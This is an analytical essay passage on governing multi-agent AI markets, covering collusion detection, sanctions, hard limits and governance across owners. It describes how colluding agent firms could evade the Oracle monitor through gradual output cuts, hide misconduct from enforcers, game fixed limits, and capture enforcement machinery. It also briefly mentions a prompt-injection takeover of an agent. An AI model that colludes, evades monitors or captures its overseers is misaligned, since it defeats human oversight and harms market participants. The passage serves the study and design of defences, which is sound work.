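An institution that punishes only the conduct listed in its manifest will miss any other misconduct. In the simulated market, the two firms could each cut production of both goods by 18%. The price would rise from 63 to 70, the same as if each firm had a monopoly, and each firm would earn about 1,580 a round instead of 1,440. But the collusion score would be zero, because the firms would be no more specialised and their shares of each good wouldn't change. The Oracle probably wouldn't detect the cut either if it were gradual, because it checks for sudden moves in the same direction, unusually similar quantities, concentration and specialisation, but not for low total output.

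A rule about total output would fix this case but not the general problem, which contracts also have. Human law deals with it partly through broad standards such as reasonable care, which courts apply to harms that no legislator foresaw. Tomašev and colleagues' regulatory layer could do something similar. They suggest that the law might hold a collective of agents liable as a single entity, as it does a company, and that insurers might charge more to cover riskier agents or refuse to cover them. A patient whom the hospital's scheduling agents had moved to an unfamiliar surgeon could then complain, even if no rule mentioned surgeons.

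This protects unwritten values only if somebody notices the harm, can trace it and has the standing to complain. It also comes too late for irreversible harm. An AI judge could apply a broad standard before an action takes effect, and Tomašev and colleagues would use such judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract. But the judge would apply its own value model, which may have the same gaps as the agents' models. Broad standards are also less predictable than a manifest, and agents can't easily weigh a penalty they can't foresee.

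### Members that outthink the enforcers

As agents get better at hiding, the penalty needed to deter them rises. In the simulated market, using Lin and colleagues' figures, a perfect division of the goods earns each firm about 356 extra a round, or a fifth of its profit. A fine of a whole round's profit therefore deters a firm only if the institution catches it in at least one round out of five. Suspension for five rounds would cost the firm about 7,200 in honest profits, which would deter it even if the institution caught it in only one round out of 20. If the firm hid well enough to be caught in only one round out of 100, neither penalty would be enough. The institution used suspension sparingly, rejecting 244 requests because the evidence hadn't lasted long enough.

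A sanction has to take away something the agent wants, so Pierucci and colleagues can't be quite right that sanctions work whatever an agent's internal goals are. The firms in the experiment had instructions to maximise profit, so fines were certain to matter to them. But some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, and the threat of suspension would hardly have deterred them. Penalising the owner might work better, since owners care about money and can replace or retrain their agents, but owners can't always foresee what their agents will do.

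Hard limits block an action outright, so they don't depend on deterrence. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues in which a separate interpreter controls where data may go. Even if a malicious message takes over the agent, the agent can't send private data to a forbidden place, whatever its goals and however well it hides them. Such limits suit harms that people can define precisely, but they must have no exploitable flaws, which capable agents are good at finding.

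More capable agents might also take over enforcement. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI, could capture the market's central machinery and disable its safeguards or turn them against others. Several independent overseers would be harder to capture than one, though they might be slower to agree on an emergency stop. As with people, rules can probably restrain agents somewhat cleverer than their enforcers if detection is fairly reliable and the worst actions are physically or technically impossible. It is much less clear that rules would restrain far cleverer agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only pairs of firms that couldn't talk to each other, and warn that agents might learn to game the Oracle's fixed limits.

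### Agents with different owners

How far rules can reach depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish singular governance (one owner), federated governance (several owners under agreed rules) and open environments (no common authority).

A single organisation can apply nearly everything in these proposals to its own agents, because it can read all the logs, impose any penalty and shut the whole collective down. Much of what companies currently do with agents fits this case. In 2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives and found that companies rarely connected agents deliberately, except in coding tools that split a job among sub-agents and simple systems that pass a query from one agent to the next.

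Federated governance is harder because members can leave, which the simulated firms could not do. A real market can take from a member only its deposit and the value of staying. If staying is worth $1,000 to an owner and a fraud would bring in $5,000, expulsion won't prevent the fraud unless the owner would also lose a deposit of at least $4,000. Honest owners may then prefer a rival market that requires a smaller deposit. The race to the bottom that Tomašev and colleagues fear between agents could recur between markets.

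Owners may also be unable to share the records that enforcers need. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Ko and colleagues on agents from different organisations, where privacy law can rule out a common log. Ko and colleagues also describe a failure in which several agents each disclose something harmless, but the disclosures together give away a secret. Only a common log would reveal this failure, because each owner could check its own agent's records and find nothing wrong.

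In open environments, there may be nobody to run an Oracle or collect a fine. Reid and colleagues describe two options for an organisation whose agents operate there. It can restrict what its agents are allowed to do, which protects only the organisation itself, or it can take part in governance that emerges from many separate bodies. They expect the most important controls, such as a common system for identifying agents, to depend on shared frameworks, public infrastructure and collective action, which no single company can supply.

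National governments can require some of this within their borders. Tomašev and colleagues also want international agreements, with ways to verify compliance, so that no country becomes a haven for agents that other markets have expelled. The fine that would make both systems wait in the undersea-cable crisis would also need international agreement, because only an authority that both nations accept could impose it.
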